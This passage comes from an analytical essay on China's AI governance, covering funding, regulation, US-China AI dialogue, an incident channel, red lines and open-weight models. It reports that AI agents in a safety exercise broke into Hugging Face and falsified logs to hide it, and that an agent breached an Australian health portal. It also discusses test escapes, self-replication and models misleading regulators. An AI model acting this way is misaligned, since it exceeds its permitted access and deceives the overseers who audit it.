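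The 15th Five-Year Plan might help bring theory and practice together. Huang Boping and Qin Xuanzi write in a 2026 article on regulating electric vehicles that it is the first such plan to propose "sandbox" and "trigger-based" regulation for emerging industries. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product under supervision and within limits. Under trigger-based regulation, officials wait to intervene until a defined event occurs or a threshold is reached. If regulators chose a dangerous AI capability as the trigger, they could act before anyone was harmed, much as under a frontier safety policy.

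### What gets funded and what gets studied

Public money for AI goes largely to economic uses. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) lists an $8.2 billion state-led fund for AI start-ups, along with state-backed laboratories and shared computing. Chen (2026) argues in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* that the state prefers to fund industrial automation over cutting-edge research. Zang, Ding and Li found in *The Quantitative Evaluation and Optimization Path of China's Artificial Intelligence Policies* that national and provincial policies focused most on economic and social development and little on national security.

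The state funds some work on risk. Its grants supported the 2021 paper on AGI and, apparently, Zeng Yi's work on co-alignment, and the National Social Science Fund helped pay for Xue and colleagues' study of policy tools. These are individual grants, so they do not show how much the National Natural Science Foundation or the ministries spend on AI safety, or what share of their AI budgets goes to it.

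A funding call can also steer researchers by how it frames a problem. A team that builds simulators could answer the National Natural Science Foundation's 2025 call for many-agent simulations with its existing work, but one studying whether agents would deceive their supervisors would have to fit that question into a simulation project or find money elsewhere.

Career incentives probably have the same effect. According to ChinaTalk, Zheng, the Politburo's lecturer, compared researchers under heavy pressure to publish to "ants on a hot wok" and said the pressure led them to choose less ambitious projects. He was talking about research in general, but the pressure may be worse for some kinds of safety work. A team can show a better benchmark score within months, but could spend years looking for hidden goals in a model without finding a reliable method. Fu Jie's doubts about his own career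 are consistent with this. Even so, Chinese researchers now publish dozens of frontier safety papers a month.

Regulation better explains why content safety attracts so much effort. Companies filed 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 in 2023, according to Singer and Sheehan. Companies offering such services to the public need people who can write test questions, filter training data and correct a model's political answers. No regulation creates similar demand for people who can detect hidden goals in a model. The CAC reinforces this focus on content because it exists to control online content and has led most of the work on AI rules.

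Sheehan reports that some companies moved from generative AI to industrial applications in response to the 2023 testing requirements.

Risks from applications also have visible victims, or at least people who expect to be harmed. Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fear of unemployment caused by AI has risen sharply over two years among ordinary people, policy specialists and apparently senior officials. The Party now also worries about this fear. Loss of control has so far occurred mostly in test environments, where few people outside the laboratories see it.

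### Can a centralised state act faster?

China has regulated some uses of AI quickly. The CAC and two ministries finalized rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media in November 2022, five days before the release of ChatGPT. The CAC soon decided these rules were not enough, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and finalized them in July. By Sheehan's count, China has issued more than half a dozen binding national AI regulations.

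Officials at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) learned about algorithms by regulating them. At early meetings, they understood so little that company representatives had to explain their systems with metaphors. Sheehan considers enforcement much more streamlined and reasonable now, after years of such meetings. This experience could be useful if the CAC began testing AI models for more dangerous abilities.

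China has been slower with broader measures. The State Council announced plans in June 2023 to begin preparing a national AI law, but the government later postponed it. In July 2024 the Party called for a system to supervise AI safety. In spring 2025, ChinaTalk found that the call had produced nothing of substance apart from the creation of CnAISDA.

Enforcement has also tightened and loosened over time. Singer and Sheehan write that between 2020 and 2022 the authorities stopped Ant Group's share offering at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and devastated the private tutoring industry. In the same period, the CAC issued algorithm rules with provisions too vague to enforce, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy". When ChatGPT appeared and the economy faltered, the government eased the pressure.

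Singer and Sheehan conclude that China tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind. If so, the strictness of enforcement depends more on China's confidence in its technology than on the level of danger. A company struggling to catch up might take its greatest risks just when officials are least willing to stop it. However, the pattern is based on only a few years of policy, and it does not clearly predict what China would do when its AI is strong but its economy is weak.

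A fast response also depends on somebody raising the alarm. The sociologists and journalists who exposed the conditions of delivery riders could talk to the riders, but outsiders have no comparable way to investigate an unreleased model, and Chinese companies publish few safety tests. The people who know most about such a model work for its developer, and many of the government's expert advisers hold posts in state universities or institutes. The Ant Group case suggests that China's leaders could halt a dangerous project almost overnight, but an engineer or adviser would first have to tell them about the danger, and they might not welcome the news.

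## China's response to calls for a slowdown and to joint rules

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American company Anthropic, called for frontier AI development to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that progress "should be slower". Commentaries in China Daily and the Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, described the call as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

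On 15 September, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. ETV Bharat quoted him as saying that no country or company could find effective solutions alone. He called for all countries to build a framework together, with the United Nations in the main role.

### The case against slowing down

Chinese critics of a slowdown argue first that it would freeze the present ranking, with American companies in front. Whether it would depends on the kind of slowdown. If every developer had to stop at a fixed level of ability that the leader had just reached, a follower three months behind would catch up in about three months, so China would gain. If everyone worked at half speed instead, the difference in ability would stay the same, but the follower would need six months to cover it, and the critics would be right. A freeze on new computing clusters would also favour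 the United States, which already has far more of them.

After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington that month, Donald Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead and meant to stay there, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Each side fears that a slowdown would help the other. The best reply to both is that negotiators could design a slowdown that treats the two countries more evenly.

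A second Chinese complaint, that the Americans are acting in bad faith, rests on US export controls. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* explained that the rules were meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in data centres abroad. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, said that Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it kept its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). American officials hardly deny wanting to keep that advantage, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We must stay ahead" the day after the summit.

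The controls are good evidence of American motives, but they are irrelevant to whether the technology is dangerous. The call for a slowdown also did not come from the government that imposed them. Trump had dismissed the warnings as a scam the day before Guo spoke. This distinction is less convincing for Anthropic, because Amodei had also called for curbs on China's AI development. But rivals can make useful agreements without trusting each other's motives. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, China, Russia and the United States, without giving up any weapons, jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

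Chinese officials also object to rules written without them. They are right that a promise among American companies would not bind Zhipu or DeepSeek, and either might build what the American companies had agreed not to build. This is a good reason for China to join the negotiations but a poor reason to oppose a slowdown, because a voluntary American pause would not hurt China and would give Chinese companies time to catch up.

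Working through the United Nations would give a say to countries that build no frontier models but could be harmed by them. It would probably be slow, however, and nearly all the leading developers are in two countries. The official line does not represent all Chinese opinion, since Huang Tiejun, Andrew Yao and others have signed calls to pause or prohibit some kinds of AI.

### What the two governments agreed

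The Chinese and US governments held their first official talks on AI in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs, that meeting was more about "setting up the table" than about producing results. When Trump visited Beijing two years later, he and Xi agreed to hold a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Guo confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Trade negotiators took charge of the new AI dialogue. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the practical reason was that the trade teams already met often and had a stable channel. AI talks would probably lean towards trade questions such as export controls as a result, according to the same analysis. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Bessent discussed AI in New York on 20 September. China's commerce ministry counts this as the first session of the dialogue, according to Global Times' *China,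 US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, and both governments published the results on 26 September, Beijing time. The table compares their accounts of that summit and of the Shenzhen meeting in November.

| Subject | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | China–US AI dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
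| Its purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next session | In November | By November |
| Incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents | A "bilateral communication channel" for SI incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Closer coordination against AI safety risks; AI always under human control | "Joint guardrails"; people involved in military decisions |

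The September texts differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported that the Chinese foreign ministry kept using "artificial intelligence" (人工智能) and said only that it respected the American term.

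Trump uses the new term for all AI because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. An "SI incident" could therefore involve an ordinary AI agent, and the dialogue's name is not evidence that the two governments are discussing machines that surpass people.

The two leaders also gave different impressions of what the talks were for. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

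On 28 September a foreign reporter asked Guo whether China had adopted the American approach. The reporter pointed out that China had long argued for broad, multilateral governance, including ethical rules, but the new mechanism covered only safety and warnings. Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to the United States, Lianhe Zaobao reported. China has accepted the narrow agreement but has not dropped its demand for broader governance.

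Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue's agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Testing before release would go well beyond the exchange of views both governments announced in September.

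After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told reporters on 20 November that the technology might be "too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails, the two of us". He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

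Bessent also said the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement.

The Chinese state media outlet Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The article does not mention guardrails. Xi's words are compatible with Trump's but do not confirm a decision to write common rules. On the same trip, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", so he is unlikely to accept the United Nations framework that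 China prefers.

By the Chinese commerce ministry's count, there has been one session of the dialogue, in September. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed a second for 27 November, but it is not clear whether it took place.

### What would count as an incident

Some people have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Neither government has explained what would justify a call or what the caller would have to disclose (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

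Recent accidents are examples of what the US and China might use the channel to discuss. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes a safety exercise in which nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. Paul Triolo, the specialist on Chinese technology policy, thought unauthorised access of this kind in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

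If an agent at a Chinese company escaped from a test and entered an American hospital's network, the Chinese government could warn the US government only if the company had reported the escape. Triolo said that both countries would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for telling the other side, and probably technical staff to handle the messages. China already has part of this in TC260's incident guidelines, but these are not binding, and a company might be reluctant to report an escape if it could lose permission to launch as a result.

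The warning would also reveal something about the company's abilities. For example, an official who reported that an unreleased model had broken through a well-defended network would show a rival how good the model was at hacking. Triolo thought the channel would last only if the two sides could protect sensitive information. The channel may work best for accidents whose effects the other country would notice anyway.

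Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks. A quick message could be very useful after an accident, because the victim might otherwise mistake the accident for an attack. After a real attack, the attacker could send the same message as an excuse, and the channel alone would not let the victim check whether it was true.

### The scientists' red lines

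Chinese and foreign scientists began to discuss common limits before their governments did. They meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of small conferences that started in Britain in October 2023 and continued in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and they publish a joint statement after each one. Signatories have included Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Xue Lan and Huang Tiejun from China, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio from abroad.

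The Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed five red lines. No AI system should be able to:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines

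The first line permits self-improvement as long as people approve it and take part. Zhipu's "smallest loop" stays within that limit because engineers still direct it. The unsupervised research that Tang Jie hopes for would probably exceed it, unless signing off once at the start counted as approval.

Models may already be close to the red line on cyberattacks, since the best of them can build a complete attack. The Fudan team and Shanghai AI Laboratory disagree about whether models have crossed the red line on self-replication, and two rival governments could disagree just as easily. The Shanghai statement of July 2025 therefore called for red lines that others can verify.

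The Chinese objection to a slowdown largely doesn't apply to these lines, because they limit particular abilities rather than the general pace of development. The same limits would apply to everyone, and the leading company would reach them first, so a Chinese official could accept them without agreeing that China should stay in second place.

The signatories cannot bind anyone, and scientists who worry about AI are more likely than others to attend such meetings. They have influence because they supply ideas that officials can use later, as they did with emergency preparedness. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, makes a similar case for unofficial contacts on military AI. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, he argues that scholars and retired officers can keep discussing risks and build a consensus that eventually supports official talks.

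### A United Nations framework and a Chinese-led body

China's own proposals cover much more than safety. Safety is one of 13 points in the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2025. Others cover subjects such as infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards and help for developing countries. Under the plan, the United Nations is the main channel for governance.

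At the same conference China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which might have its headquarters in Shanghai. Xi promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that November. He said it could set rules for governance and make AI a public good for the international community, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The United States had already rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies. In September 2026 the reporter who questioned Guo described the organisation as recently founded.

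China has an interest in this approach because a body in Shanghai would help it win customers and set standards. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, at the July 2026 conference. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race. The partner countries may still benefit, because many of them need affordable AI more urgently than they want protection from superintelligence.

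*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, makes the fullest argument for a United Nations framework. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led contributors from Chinese research institutes, several foreign universities, and companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. They argue that no country can control the risks alone or escape them, because data, models and attacks cross borders. They consider the present system fragmented, with countries at different levels of development pursuing different priorities.

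They support this with figures from an OECD monitor, which recorded about 400 AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. The monitor relies on news reports, so part of the increase reflects greater attention to AI.

Zeng and colleagues also write in the report that export controls have not effectively restricted the spread of AI, may weaken the countries that impose them, and leave less room for cooperation. The point about cooperation is plausible, given how often Chinese complaints mention the controls. But the claim that they have not effectively restricted AI's spread is harder to reconcile with Chinese companies' own accounts, since Liang Wenfeng named the chip embargo as DeepSeek's main problem.

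Ó hÉigeartaigh's role shows that a Western scholar could support the general approach. But the writing group came entirely from the conference and Chinese institutions, several of them connected with Zeng. The report is therefore better evidence of what Chinese experts want than of an international consensus.

A wider agreement could include countries that are affected by AI incidents but left out of a purely bilateral one. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian health portal, for example, and Australia has no part in the channel between Washington and Beijing.

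### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight release is the hardest case for any joint rule because developers cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded, even after a warning through the incident channel. An effective rule would therefore have to apply before publication.

China's argument for open models has merit. A university or small company can adapt an open model without paying for its training. Researchers can examine it without the developer's permission, which makes hidden weaknesses easier to find. A country that has lost access to American chips also has good reason to value a model that no foreign government can switch off. The Action Plan similarly supports open-source communities as a way to share technology and lower the cost of entry.

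Openness also suits Chinese companies, because it attracts users abroad to developers that are a few months behind and might struggle to sell a closed model at the same price. The principled argument for openness may still be right, but it coincides with these companies' commercial interests.

American officials emphasise the danger. Bessent was wrong to say after the Shenzhen summit that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", since OpenAI's models were behind the two break-ins that VOA describes. A better-founded concern is that attackers can easily get around the safeguards of a capable open model such as GLM-5.3.

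A joint rule could require every developer to test for dangerous abilities and withhold the weights of a model that crossed a threshold. The same rule would apply in both countries, but it would mostly restrict Chinese companies, because the leading American ones seldom publish their weights. Chinese negotiators would have reason to see it as another attempt to preserve American dominance, unless the Americans accepted limits on closed models too. For example, a closed model that crossed the same threshold might be available only to approved users, and both governments might have to be told about it before release.

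A delay would be easier to accept than a ban. A joint rule could require the kind of restricted early period that Zhipu chose for GLM-5.3. Software companies could use that time to find and fix flaws before attackers had the model. The American lead might help, because testers would usually have seen the same ability in a closed model some months earlier and would know what to look for.

Waiting would give much less protection against a model that sought power for itself, because nobody would know which flaw to repair. To prevent that danger, the developer would have to permanently remove the harmful ability or tendency before publishing the model, which researchers cannot yet do reliably.

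The Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the best open models, so it may be less committed to openness than its diplomacy suggests. Limits meant to keep technology out of foreign hands would differ from limits meant for safety, since they might keep a dangerous model from American users while Chinese companies continued to use it.
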